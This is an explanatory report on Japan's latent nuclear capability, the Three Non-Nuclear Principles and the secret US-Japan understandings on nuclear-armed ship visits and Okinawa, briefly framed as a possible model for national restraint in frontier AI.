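# Japan's latent nuclear capability and whether it could be a model for restraint in frontier AI

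## What do "latent capability" and "recessed deterrent" mean?

A state has nuclear latency if it has the material, facilities and skills to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but has not built any. Japan is the most commonly cited example. It is the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, it has renounced nuclear weapons, and it relies on the United States to deter attacks on it. It also runs a large civilian nuclear industry and holds tonnes of plutonium, the metal at the core of the Nagasaki bomb. Japanese governments have maintained this combination for half a century, though Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026), writing on the possible spread of nuclear weapons among US allies, warn against taking Japan's non-nuclear status for granted. The Japanese case also raises the question of whether a state could forgo the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems while keeping the means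 to build them.

### Two routes to the material

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms can sustain a fast chain reaction. Producing this material is usually the hardest part of making a first weapon, and there are two ways to do it.

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the fissile isotope uranium-235. Enrichment plants raise that share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent. Operators can reach the higher level with the same centrifuges by rearranging them or feeding the product through again. Enriching uranium to reactor grade is already more than half of the work of enriching it to weapons grade.

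The other route is reprocessing. Plutonium forms inside any uranium-fuelled reactor as the common isotope, uranium-238, absorbs neutrons. To extract it, chemists chop up the spent fuel, dissolve it in nitric acid and use solvents to separate out the plutonium and the leftover uranium. The civilian purpose is to recycle the plutonium, which a fuel factory blends with uranium to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel for reactors. Until then, the separated plutonium sits in storage. It no longer has the intense radiation that makes spent fuel hard to steal or handle, and a weapons programme could use it. A government that wants only electricity and a closed fuel cycle therefore still acquires much of what it would need to make a bomb. Pilat's 2014 workshop report, *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, traces latency to this dual use of nuclear technology.

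The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, measures such material in "significant quantities". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, defines one as the approximate amount at which inspectors cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more). The amounts allow for losses in processing, so they differ from a critical mass, the least material that will sustain a chain reaction. One tonne of plutonium is 125 significant quantities, which is why a stockpile in tonnes attracts attention whatever its owner intends.

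### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty asks

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five members to keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All others join as non-nuclear-weapon states. Under Article II of the text, published by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), each of these states undertakes not to receive nuclear weapons from anyone, manufacture or otherwise acquire them, or seek help in making them. It also accepts safeguards under Article III. In exchange, it keeps the right to civilian nuclear energy under Article IV, and all parties promise in Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament. Japan signed the treaty in 1970 and ratified it in 1976.

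Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounts, measurements, cameras, seals and visits. The IAEA describes their purpose as the early detection of material diverted from civilian use or of misused technology. According to the reference entry *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, the treaty requires safeguards only of the non-nuclear states. Inspectors cannot stop a government that decides to seize its own plutonium, but they can raise the alarm while other governments still have time to act.

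None of this rules out latency. Enrichment and reprocessing are lawful under safeguards, and the negotiators never defined "manufacture". In *仮想的核戦力概念と「核兵器のない世界」*, a paper on virtual nuclear forces from Japan's defence research institute, Ichimasa (2011) reports one interpretation of that omission, which is that the ban doesn't cover theoretical research on weapons. A party may also withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A state can therefore come technically close to a weapon without breaking its commitments.

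### Latency, hedging and the threshold

*Japan's Nuclear Latency* (Albessard, 2022), a report for the French defence ministry's research institute, uses the safeguards specialist John Carlson's definition of latency as a situation in which a peaceful programme has given a state dual-use capabilities that could be used to produce weapons. Carlson adds that latency may be inadvertent or deliberate. A reprocessing plant built to save uranium, for example, creates latency even if nobody wanted the option of building a bomb.

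Latent capability is hard to measure. In 1984 the political scientist Stephen Meyer drew up a list of indicators that included uranium deposits, nitric acid production, metallurgists, electrical capacity and explosives specialists. Scott Sagan reviewed such schemes in 2010 and concluded that any general measure of latency was likely to be "a chimera". A more modest measure is breakout time, the time from a decision to build until the capability exists. Many analysts, especially those who write about Iran, count only the time until the state has enough material for a first device, although a working weapon would take longer.

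Hedging adds intention to latent capability. Levite (2002), in *Never Say Never Again*, placed it between the pursuit of nuclear weapons and the abandonment of a weapons programme. His definition, which Albessard calls the one most widely used for Japan, is "a national strategy of maintaining, or at least appearing to maintain, a viable option" to acquire nuclear weapons fairly rapidly. The option must rest on the state's own technical capacity, and acquiring a weapon may take from several weeks to a few years. Because a government that only appears to maintain the option is also hedging, outside observers cannot settle whether a state is hedging by inspecting its plants. Levite described Japan as the most salient example of hedging up to that time.

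Hughes (2007), however, found in *Why Japan Will Not Go Nuclear (Yet)* that Japan had never carried out hedging as a coherent national strategy, although its leaders had taken care to keep the option legally open. In a 2013 chapter, Samuels and Schoff adopt Levite's term but note that Mike Mochizuki describes much the same behaviour as "pragmatic pacifism". All these accounts describe the same factories, but they disagree about whether anyone planned them with a bomb in mind. The answer depends on evidence in the Japanese archives.

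"Threshold state" is the loosest of these terms. It means a state that analysts judge able to build a nuclear weapon soon after deciding to, though they differ on how soon. Some also use the term to imply restraint. Maria Rost Rublee, whom Albessard cites, calls Japan a threshold state because it has the capability and has shown, by following the non-proliferation rules, that it does not intend to build a weapon.

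Understanding the types of hedger requires the concept of extended deterrence, a nuclear-armed state's pledge to defend an ally with all its forces, including nuclear ones. The United States has made this pledge to Japan, and people often call it the nuclear umbrella. Albessard explains that the pledge is difficult to make credible because Washington must persuade both the enemy and the ally that it would risk nuclear war for somebody else's territory. If the ally stops believing this, it has a reason to want its own nuclear weapons.

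Vipin Narang, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built this into a typology in his book *Seeking the Bomb* (2022). Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of the book, sets out the questions in order:

- Does the state face an acute threat? If it does not, Narang expects *technical hedging*: the state develops useful technology and leaves the matter there. Argentina and Brazil are his examples.
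- If it does, has a great power given it a formal guarantee? If so, he expects *insurance hedging*, in which the state shortens its path to a weapon in case the guarantee fails.
- If it has no guarantee, is there a domestic consensus for the bomb? Without one the state becomes a *hard hedger*, as Sweden and Switzerland did. With one it stops hedging and starts building.

Narang classes Japan as an insurance hedger, and MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* puts Germany in the same category. According to that article, his model classifies more than 85 per cent of the historical cases correctly. If the American guarantee failed, Japan would move on to the third question in Narang's sequence, whether its politicians and voters agree on wanting a bomb. If they did not, Japan would become a hard hedger, still without a bomb. Shaw says nobody has ever demonstrated such a consensus in Japan.

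### Where the recessed deterrent comes from

Latency describes what a state could do. A recessed deterrent is a capability left unassembled or unbuilt but still meant to make adversaries cautious. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, finds this idea in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, the first serious American plan for international control of atomic energy. Its drafters recognized that an international authority could never physically stop a government from seizing the nuclear plants on its soil, so they proposed spreading the plants among the main powers. Any government that seized its own plants would then know the others could do the same.

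Jonathan Schell, an American writer and disarmament campaigner, revived the idea in *The Abolition* (1984). He wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without first founding a world government, and the usual objection was that someone would cheat. Schell answered that the knowledge of how to build the weapons would survive abolition and could itself deter cheating, because any state that rearmed would soon face others that had done the same. In this "weaponless deterrence", he wrote, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". He intended the readiness to be real and regulated, and according to Ichimasa, he discussed lead times such as six weeks to put 100 warheads on military aircraft.

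Michael Mazarr's "virtual nuclear arsenals", the subject of a volume he edited in 1997, were less drastic. The nuclear powers would take their weapons apart, for instance by removing warheads from missiles, and keep the parts under monitoring. Each could still threaten to reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of deterrence, thought that rivals who watched each other and raced to rebuild would be less stable than rivals with weapons ready, and that a dismantled force gave no assured means of striking back.

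The phrase "recessed deterrence" comes from India. *Recessed Deterrence in South Asia* (2023) credits it to Jasjit Singh, an air commodore who directed a defence institute in New Delhi, and says Ashley Tellis developed it in 2001. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and had since kept its option open. In *The challenges of strategic defence*, an article published in the magazine Frontline a month before India's nuclear tests of May 1998, Singh proposed that India stop short of deploying weapons but keep warheads, delivery systems and infrastructure ready for rapid deployment. He expected India to have at least 250 kg of weapons-grade plutonium by 2000, which he thought enough for fifty-odd bombs (about 5 kg each, well under the IAEA's figure of 8 kg). He considered missiles the weak point and wanted four to six test flights a year. He also insisted that India tell its adversary about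 the deterrent, and regarded leaving the adversary to guess as a different policy.

After the 1998 tests, the term shifted towards weapons that India had built but kept unassembled. Ghoshal (2016) uses it in *India's Recessed Deterrence Posture* for warheads stored apart from their missiles and aircraft. He distinguishes this from "non-weaponised deterrence", in which a state gathers fissile material and technology but never completes a warhead.

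The label "recessed deterrent" fits Japan only in part. Satoshi Morimoto used the words "latent deterrent" while he was Japan's defence minister, and Albessard argues that Tokyo cultivates ambiguity to restrain China and North Korea. But the Indian original was part of a weapons programme, with a tested device, plutonium outside international inspection and missiles under development to carry the warheads. Japan has no weapons programme, and its plutonium is under safeguards. Singh also considered relying on a nuclear ally's protection instead of an Indian deterrent and rejected the idea on principle, whereas Japan chose that protection. Schell's and Mazarr's proposals fit Japan even less well, because they were meant for nuclear powers disarming together, and Japan faces China and North Korea, which already have warheads. Ichimasa, who sorts "virtual nuclear forces" into three kinds, discusses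 Japan as a state with surplus fissile material and as one aware of its own potential, and treats both separately from the Schell and Mazarr proposals.

Ford distinguishes a capability that a government deliberately maintains to deter others from an option that arises as a by-product of dual-use technology. Few dispute that Japan has a latent capability, but calling it a recessed deterrent also makes a claim about its purpose, which needs separate evidence.

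### Two terms from artificial intelligence

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable in the world at a given date. A state has latent frontier AI capacity if it trains no frontier models but has the chips, electric power, capital, data and skilled people to start. Some people fear that developers racing one another will build systems nobody can reliably control, so they propose that states forgo frontier AI.

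## What do the Three Non-Nuclear Principles commit Japan to?

The Three Non-Nuclear Principles are Japan's policy of not possessing, not producing and not permitting the introduction of nuclear weapons. The wording comes from Prime Minister Eisaku Sato's statement to a committee of the Diet, Japan's parliament, on 11 December 1967. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes the statement in English as *Three Non-Nuclear Principles*.

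The first two principles concern Japan's own conduct, while the third, non-introduction, mainly concerns the United States, because any nuclear weapons brought into Japan would arrive on American ships or aircraft or at American bases. According to *非核三原則について* (2022), a briefing paper by former foreign minister Katsuya Okada, the government has for over half a century counted even a short port call by a nuclear-armed ship as introduction.

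### From the Lucky Dragon to Okinawa

In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese tuna boat, the Daigo Fukuryu Maru (Lucky Dragon No. 5). Albessard's *Japan and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) traces the national movement against nuclear weapons to this incident. By early 1955, about 32 million people, in a country of about 88 million, had signed a petition for a ban. Politicians took notice, and by the end of the 1950s ministers had told the Diet that Japan would not make, possess or admit nuclear weapons, according to Akira Kurosaki's *佐藤政権の核政策とアメリカの「核の傘」*, a study of the Sato government's nuclear policy that draws on declassified records. Sato restated this existing position, and the name came slightly later. Shinohara's *日本社会党による国会質問の一側面* (2019) dates a prime minister's first use of the phrase "three non-nuclear principles" to 30 January 1968.

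China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, just over three weeks before Sato took office. Hughes recounts that in December Sato told the American ambassador, and in January 1965 told President Lyndon Johnson, that if China had nuclear weapons, Japan should have them too. On 12 January he asked Johnson privately about the defence of Japan. Johnson replied that Japan had no nuclear weapons and the United States did, and that if Japan needed the American deterrent, he would honour the commitment. In Kurosaki's account, Sato answered that this was what he had wanted to hear, but that he could not say so openly. The next day's communiqué mentioned only an American pledge to defend Japan against "any armed attack".

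Sato was blunter with Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary. He expected the United States to "retaliate immediately using nuclear weapons" if Japan and China went to war, according to Japanese diplomatic papers reported by Dawn. He added that the Americans could do this from the sea. The Japan Times noted in *Sato wanted U.S. ready to nuke China* that the remark could be taken as tacit consent to nuclear arms in Japanese territory.

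Sato's interest in a Japanese bomb then faded. Kurosaki attributes this partly to American opposition to the spread of nuclear weapons and probably more to Sato's judgement that the Japanese public would not accept a bomb. On a second visit to Washington, in November 1967, Sato told McNamara that he had firmly decided against nuclear weapons and would rely on the American nuclear umbrella. He also asked Johnson to apply the 1965 promise to a nuclear attack as he would to any other.

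That visit was mainly about Okinawa. The United States had governed the islands since 1945 and, according to Samuels and Schoff, kept some 1,200 nuclear weapons there in the 1960s. Johnson agreed to decide within two or three years when to return them to Japan, but his government was reluctant to give up free use of the bases or the right to store nuclear weapons there. When Sato came home, opposition members pressed him to say whether Okinawa would come back without the weapons. He affirmed the three principles and said they would cover the Ogasawara Islands, which the United States was to return within a year, but he left open whether the ban on introducing nuclear weapons would apply to Okinawa.

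Hughes reports that Sato at first intended to ban only possession and manufacture, and that the General Council of his Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) added the third principle for reasons that remain unclear.

### The four pillars

Sato soon surrounded the principles with other commitments. On 30 January 1968, in answer to a question from his own party, he told the Diet that Japan's nuclear policy had four pillars:

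- keeping the three principles;
- working for nuclear disarmament, starting with whatever steps were practicable;
- relying on the American deterrent against nuclear threats, and on Japan's own forces against conventional invasion;
- promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy as a top national priority.

(*Japan Nuclear Overview*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, gives a different four, with the Atomic Energy Basic Act and the NPT in place of disarmament and nuclear energy.)

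The third pillar, dependence on American nuclear weapons, was the new one. According to Kurosaki, no Japanese leader had previously told the public that this was government policy. Sato wanted voters to accept it before he negotiated over Okinawa, and he hoped to cure what he called the country's "nuclear allergy".

Sato used the pillars within a week. Three opposition parties had tabled resolutions against nuclear weapons, and some LDP managers were inclined to support one to keep Diet business moving. A resolution would have limited Sato's options, because he still thought he might have to accept Okinawa's return with nuclear weapons still there. His adviser Kei Wakaizumi, a scholar of international politics, suggested arguing that Japan could maintain the three principles only together with the other three policies, so the Diet should not endorse them alone. Sato made that argument on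 5 February, and the resolutions failed. In March the LDP supported the principles on the premise that the American deterrent kept Japan safe.

Taken literally, the LDP's version makes the renunciation conditional on American protection. This fits Narang's description of an insurance hedger, although a politician's argument for blocking a resolution is weak evidence of a strategy.

The obstacle disappeared in November 1969, when Sato and President Richard Nixon agreed that Okinawa would return in 1972 without nuclear weapons, though a secret understanding qualified this. On 24 November 1971, the day the Diet approved the Okinawa agreement, the House of Representatives unanimously adopted a resolution on the principles. Hughes describes the vote as a way to break a deadlock between the LDP and the opposition over the terms of Okinawa's return.

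Sato received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974, largely for this policy. Yet The Japan Times' *Peace Prize winner Sato called nonnuclear policy nonsense* (2000) describes a January 1969 telegram in which the departing American ambassador reported that Sato had called the policy nonsense. The telegram is one diplomat's record of a farewell call, but it agrees with the recollection of Sato's secretary, whom Hughes cites, that Sato had raised the nuclear issue more to start a debate about defence than to express support for the principles. The telegram does not show that Sato still wanted a bomb, and by then he had told the Americans in private that he had decided against one.

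### What binds a government

The principles are only one of four layers of rules, which differ in what they cover and in how a government could change them.

| Layer | What it rules out | Legal force | Could a cabinet change it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution, Article 9 | Forces beyond the minimum for self-defence | Supreme law | Not the text, though the executive largely controls its interpretation |
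| Atomic Energy Basic Act (1955) | Any use of atomic energy that is not peaceful | Statute | No, the Diet must amend it |
| NPT (ratified 1976) | Making, receiving or controlling nuclear weapons | Treaty | Not the text; withdrawal takes three months' notice |
| Three Non-Nuclear Principles | Possession, production and introduction | Policy, backed by Diet resolutions | Yes, in law |

Japan's constitution is less of an obstacle to nuclear weapons than is often assumed. Article 9 renounces war and the threat or use of force to settle international disputes. Japanese governments have read it as allowing the minimum military strength needed for self-defence, and they have never said that all nuclear weapons exceed that minimum. Hughes traces this reading from Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi in May 1957, through the head of the Cabinet Legislation Bureau in 1965, to Prime Minister Shinzo Abe in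 November 2006. In 1970 the Defense Agency made it doctrine that Japan could lawfully possess a small-yield nuclear weapon if it stayed within the minimum and did not threaten other countries offensively.

According to the 2004 defence white paper, the constitution prohibits weapons suited only to "the wholesale destruction of another country", such as intercontinental missiles and long-range strategic bombers. That limit could change, as others have. In 1952 the agency then responsible for defence considered jet fighters unconstitutional, but Japan later bought them. The Supreme Court can rule only after somebody brings a challenge, so in practice the Legislation Bureau, part of the executive, decides what the constitution permits.

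The Atomic Energy Basic Act is a firmer barrier. Article 2 confines research, development and use of atomic energy to peaceful purposes, under democratic management. A bomb programme would require amending the Act, with open debate and votes in the Diet. The Act also established the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body that checks that nuclear planning complies with it. When Yasuo Fukuda, then chief cabinet secretary, repeated in 2002 that the constitution allowed nuclear weapons, the commissioners discussed how to respond to what they regarded as a breach of the Act. But they have no veto over amendments, and Hughes concludes that they could do little to stop one except appeal to public opinion. He adds that reforms since the 1990s have given prime ministers more control over party money and candidates, and so more power to push an amendment through.

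The NPT turned the first two principles into promises to other countries. Japan hesitated for years before joining. According to a pocketbook from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, the state nuclear research body, critics thought the treaty was weak on disarmament and on the security of states without nuclear weapons, treated civilian nuclear energy unequally, and lasted too long. They also objected that China and France had not joined. The government signed on 3 February 1970, a month before the treaty took effect. Nearly a hundred states had signed by then, and ministers feared that staying out would suggest Japan wanted a bomb. Japan did not ratify the treaty until 8 June 1976. Foreign ministry officials told Hughes that Japan gave up the option of its own nuclear weapons when it ratified.

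The NPT does not contain the third principle, and Japanese diplomats had worked to keep it out. In December 1966, a year before Sato's statement, Japan's ambassador in Washington secretly asked the head of the American arms control agency to make sure the treaty would not rule out placing nuclear weapons in Japan. According to Kurosaki, the worry was that if the treaty barred American weapons, conservatives who wanted an armed and neutral Japan could argue that the alliance had lost its value.

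The principles themselves are set out in Diet resolutions, which express the will of a chamber but do not legally bind the government. The resolutions do carry political weight, and the Diet has added to it by passing more of them. Okada lists further resolutions by the foreign affairs committees of both houses in 1976, by the full lower house in 1978 and by both houses in 1982. *Revisiting Japan's Non-Nuclear Principles* (Kuramitsu 2026) quotes one of the 1976 texts, which calls on the government to carry out the principles faithfully "under all circumstances". Politicians refer to the principles as *kokuze*, or national policy.

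*Three Non-nuclear Principles have been confirmed by successive governments as 'national policy'*, from Japan Press Weekly, a Communist Party publication, collects statements on whether the principles bind later cabinets. In 1975 Prime Minister Takeo Miki said that no future cabinet could alter them. His successor Takeo Fukuda told the Diet in 1978 that every government must defend them as long as the resolution stands. In 2002 Fukuda's son Yasuo compared the principles to the constitution and said that, since people were calling for it to be changed, the principles might change too.

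A cabinet acting alone therefore has little legal room to change the first two principles, because the Basic Act and the NPT back them. It has much more room on the third, which depends mainly on policy. Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the government was considering an emergency exception in its National Security Strategy that would leave the three principles formally intact. Domestic law may still set some limits on the third principle. Adnkronos' *Japan Reaffirms Commitment to Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (2025) quotes the chief cabinet secretary rejecting nuclear sharing, the stationing of American weapons in Japan, as unacceptable under "domestic laws" as well as the principles.

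### Why the principles never became law

Survivors of the atomic bombings have long asked for the principles to be written into law. Successive LDP governments have refused, and Albessard sees the same motive in this as in the four pillars, to stop Japan's rejection of nuclear weapons from overshadowing its dependence on American ones. A statute would add fairly little to the first two principles. It would mainly affect the third, by making any exception for an American ship, even in a war, a breach of Japanese law instead of a political decision.

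The LDP has not been unanimous about this. In 2004 its committee on constitutional reform produced a draft that would have written all three principles into the constitution, a stronger guarantee than the one the survivors wanted. Later drafts left the proposal out.

### Rejecting the weapons and relying on them

Japanese governments defend the combination by arguing that neighbouring states have nuclear weapons, so Japan needs another country's protection until everyone gives them up. On this view, the nuclear umbrella makes it safe for Japan to have no bomb. The public seems to hold both positions too. In a 2023 survey that Albessard cites, 66.8 per cent supported disarmament efforts and 85 per cent wanted to keep extended deterrence.

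Kurosaki argues that Japan chose this combination, and that it was neither inevitable nor imposed by Washington. Japan could have asked for a share in planning and operating American nuclear forces, as European allies did, but this would have conflicted with the third principle. It could also have pressed the nuclear powers to promise never to use nuclear weapons against states that had none. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, proposed a version of this in 1966 that was compatible with all three principles. Washington opposed it because it wanted to keep the option of using nuclear weapons first, and Tokyo preferred the American guarantee. Kurosaki concedes that neither alternative had much chance, but I think the record of Sato's talks in Washington supports his view that Japan chose to depend on the United States.

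Japan's reliance on American nuclear deterrence limits its disarmament diplomacy. Japan has submitted disarmament resolutions to the United Nations General Assembly every year since 1994. But according to NTI, it declined to join a 2012 statement on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons because parts of the text conflicted with that reliance. It joined a year later, after its diplomats had worked on the wording. In 2016 it voted against opening negotiations on a treaty to ban nuclear weapons, and in 2017 it explained its objections on the first day of the talks and then stayed out. Many survivors of the atomic bombings were dismayed. The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have urged the government to find security without the American nuclear umbrella.

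The military tension comes almost entirely from the third principle, non-introduction. American protection does not require Japan to own or build nuclear weapons, but it may require American ones to pass through Japanese ports and waters. Until 1972, American weapons on Okinawa eased the problem because they were nearby but outside Japanese administration. Elsewhere, Kuramitsu explains, a strict reading of non-introduction would have hampered American nuclear operations, and the two governments avoided the conflict through flexible interpretation and secret understandings.

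## What did Japan and the United States secretly agree about nuclear weapons in transit?

The understandings depended on the meaning of "introduction". Japanese governments counted even a port call by a ship carrying nuclear weapons as introduction, but American officials used the word only for weapons placed or installed on Japanese soil, so in their view ships could carry them in and out of port. Both governments knew of the difference by 1963 at the latest, and neither pressed the other to resolve it. The fullest account is the expert panel's report (2010), which six scholars wrote for Japan's foreign minister after reading the ministry's secret files.

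### The 1960 record of discussion

In January 1960 Japan and the United States signed a security treaty to replace the 1951 treaty, which had given Japan almost no say over American bases. Notes exchanged with the new treaty required "prior consultation" with Japan on three matters: major changes in the deployment of American forces into Japan, major changes in their equipment, and combat operations from Japanese bases other than to defend Japan. The notes contain no reference to nuclear weapons or ships.

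On 6 January 1960, Foreign Minister Aiichiro Fujiyama and the American ambassador, Douglas MacArthur II, initialled an unpublished "record of discussion" that explained what the notes meant. Clause 2A defined a major change in equipment as "the introduction into Japan of nuclear weapons", including medium- and long-range missiles, and the building of bases for them. Clause 2C exempted "present procedures" from prior consultation, including those for the entry of American warships into Japanese waters and ports. Those procedures required the Americans to give notice of a visit, but not to disclose whether the ship carried nuclear weapons.

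American officials took clause 2C to exempt port calls. The Japanese Communist Party (2010), whose leader had confronted the government with the text in the Diet in 2000, argues that the record is therefore a secret pact. The panel disagreed. It traced the clause to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, after which Washington wanted to ensure that the new rules would not hamper routine movements of ships and aircraft. The clause also covers small ground units, so the American reading would have allowed a nuclear-armed army unit to move into Japan without consultation, which would have defeated the purpose of the rule.

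Some American evidence supports the panel. A collection of declassified papers that Wampler (2009) edited for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, includes a summary prepared for the US secretary of state in about June 1960. The summary describes an "interpretation" that American officials believed both sides shared, and somebody has crossed out the word "agreement". The panel cites an internal American study from the mid-1960s, which concluded that the two governments had reached no specific understanding on the point.

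Negotiators on both sides knew about the issue. In July 1958 Japanese officials drafted a letter requiring Japan's consent even for nuclear weapons on ships and aircraft that entered temporarily, but they apparently never showed it to the Americans. In September Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, asked MacArthur about ships with nuclear weapons. MacArthur replied that the Japanese government would never bring the matter up, and that if the Americans asked, the answer would clearly be no. His instructions were to confirm with Tokyo that such visits would continue as before. Surviving records show only that he told the Japanese that existing procedures for warships would continue. Fujiyama recalled in 1981 that MacArthur had told him nobody could say which ships carried nuclear weapons, and that the two had never clarified the matter.

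Both governments had reasons not to make clear whether port calls required consultation. The United States would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons. If it had consulted Japan about the ships that did, any visit without consultation would have identified a ship that did not. To protect the policy, it would have had to keep all its warships out of Japanese ports, and the panel thought the alliance could not have worked on those terms. A Japanese government that openly exempted port calls might have lost the treaty to public anger.

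### Breakfast with the ambassador

On 6 March 1963, during a debate about visits by American nuclear-powered submarines, Prime Minister Hayato Ikeda told the Diet that Japan would not let ships with nuclear warheads call at its ports. Officials in Washington suspected that the previous cabinet had never briefed Ikeda's government. After discussions that included President John F. Kennedy, they told Ambassador Edwin Reischauer to explain the American position to Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira.

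Reischauer and Ohira met over breakfast on 3 April. Ohira had no Japanese copy of the 1960 record, so Reischauer went through the English text with him. Reischauer explained that "introduction", in Japanese *mochikomu* (to bring in), meant placing or installing nuclear weapons on Japanese territory. According to the cable that Wampler published, Ohira noted that, in this sense, the word did not cover the "hypothetical" case of weapons on a ship in Japanese waters. Reischauer reported that they had reached full mutual understanding.

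Whether Ohira agreed to anything is less certain. Melvin Laird, the US defence secretary, wrote in 1972 that Ohira had confirmed the American reading and that no Japanese government had challenged it since. But Ohira had come to the breakfast unprepared and probably alone, and the panel found no Japanese record of the conversation. The embassy's interpreter remembered him answering "hai", which can mean "yes" or "I see". In 1977 Thomas Shoesmith, a former senior diplomat at the embassy, told Japanese officials that the US government no longer believed Ohira had accepted its position. Still, after the breakfast the Japanese government could not claim ignorance of the American position, and it did not object.

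Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Documents show U.S. pressed Japan in 1964 not to reverse* quotes a State Department telegram of September 1964 that suggested Reischauer approach Ohira again to find out how far the substance of their talk had spread within the Japanese government. That December, Reischauer apparently gave Sato, by then prime minister, the same explanation he had given Ohira.

### Keeping two public positions

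In January 1968 Fumihiko Togo, a diplomat who had helped negotiate the treaty, set out the policy in an internal memorandum. Neither side could change its position, he wrote, so neither had pursued the matter far. He saw no choice but to continue this way until conditions around Japan, or Japanese attitudes to nuclear weapons, changed greatly. Officials used his memorandum to brief prime ministers and foreign ministers until 1989.

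Ministers continued to say in public that a nuclear-armed ship would require prior consultation, and that American ships could not be carrying nuclear weapons because the United States had not asked for it. They also denied that the record of discussion existed. The panel called these explanations dishonest and said they included plain lies. American officials said publicly only that they honoured their treaty obligations. But one wrote privately in October 1969 that both sides had worked on the "tacit assumption that transit was permissible", and asked whether to "let this sleeping dog lie".

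The exception also grew. In 1972 the US Navy wanted to base an aircraft carrier at Yokosuka, near Tokyo. U. Alexis Johnson, then acting secretary of state, warned that even Japanese people who tolerated occasional visits by nuclear-armed ships would see a home port differently. Laird rejected basing carriers there without nuclear weapons. The USS Midway moved to Yokosuka in 1973, and American officials classed its presence as "extended visits". The panel could not establish whether the two governments had made a special arrangement for it.

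One Japanese cabinet, that of Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka, considered telling the public. In September 1974 Gene LaRocque, a retired American rear admiral, testified to Congress that ships capable of carrying nuclear weapons did carry them and did not unload them before entering foreign ports. Ohira, by then finance minister, wanted to settle the matter, and officials drafted a definition of "introduction" that excluded simple passage and port calls. Tanaka raised the problem with President Gerald Ford, but his government fell in December and his successor, Takeo Miki, dropped the plan. In March 1975 Foreign Minister Kiichi Miyazawa told the American ambassador that if Tokyo changed its policy openly, protesters would physically block American ships from its ports. Miyazawa later told interviewers that he knew of no secret pact. The National Institute for Defense Studies, the defence ministry's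 research arm, contrasts that denial with the record of his 1975 talks.

By mid-1981 few people believed the official account. Reischauer described the American reading of "introduction" in a newspaper interview that May. In two newspaper polls the following month, 77 and 80 per cent of respondents said the government was not keeping nuclear weapons out. The denials still spared the government from having to authorise the visits or ask Washington to stop them.

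### The minute on Okinawa

The other secret understanding concerned weapons on land. In May 1969 Nixon decided he would consider removing nuclear weapons from Okinawa if the United States kept emergency storage and transit rights there. Sato wanted no secret agreement, and his diplomats tried to meet the American demand in the public communiqué, with wording that promised Okinawa's return in keeping with Japan's nuclear policy but "without prejudice" to the American position on prior consultation. In October, while waiting for an answer, Sato told his officials he now regarded the third principle as a mistake.

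Meanwhile his adviser Wakaizumi was negotiating privately with Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. They drafted an "agreed minute", which Sato and Nixon signed on 19 November 1969 in a side room at the White House, on the pretext of looking at works of art. In the minute, Nixon said that "in time of great emergency" the United States would need to bring nuclear weapons back to Okinawa and have transit rights there, with prior consultation. Wakaizumi had persuaded Kissinger to use that term instead of "prior notice". Nixon expected a favourable response, and wanted existing storage sites, including those at Kadena, Naha and Henoko, kept ready. Sato replied that his government "will meet these requirements without delay", which committed it to agreeing before any consultation took place.

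Each leader was to keep one copy of the minute in his office. Wakaizumi revealed the minute in a 1994 book, and in December 2009 the press reported that Sato's family had the signed Japanese copy. The Foreign Ministry's internal report (2010) found that copy nearly identical to the text in the book.

### The investigation of 2009 and 2010

For decades the LDP had denied that there were any secret pacts. The Democratic Party of Japan replaced it in government in September 2009, and on the 16th the new foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, ordered a search of the files. Officials went through 4,423 files in Tokyo and at the embassy in Washington. They found two copies of the 1960 record and concluded that the governments had understood it differently, and the ministry released 331 documents. The panel, chaired by Shinichi Kitaoka of the University of Tokyo, reviewed the officials' work and reported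 on 9 March 2010.

The panel defined a secret pact in two ways. In the narrow sense, it is a written agreement, kept from the public, that differs in an important way from what the governments have published. In the broad sense, the agreement may be tacit.

| Subject | What the two sides understood | The panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Port calls by nuclear-armed ships, 1960s | Ships might call without consultation, and neither government would protest | Secret pact in the broad sense |
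| War in Korea, 1960 | American forces could go into action from Japan without consultation in an emergency | Secret pact, in the narrow sense according to the National Institute for Defense Studies |
| Nuclear weapons on Okinawa, 1969 | Japan would agree to their return in a great emergency | Not necessarily a secret pact |
| Restoring land on Okinawa, 1971 | Japan would supply the $4 million that the United States was to pay landowners | Secret pact in the broad sense |

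The panel rejected the claim that clause 2C alone proved a secret pact on port calls, but it thought the ministry's finding of a misunderstanding was incomplete. The governments disagreed about what the record meant, but they cooperated to keep the disagreement quiet.

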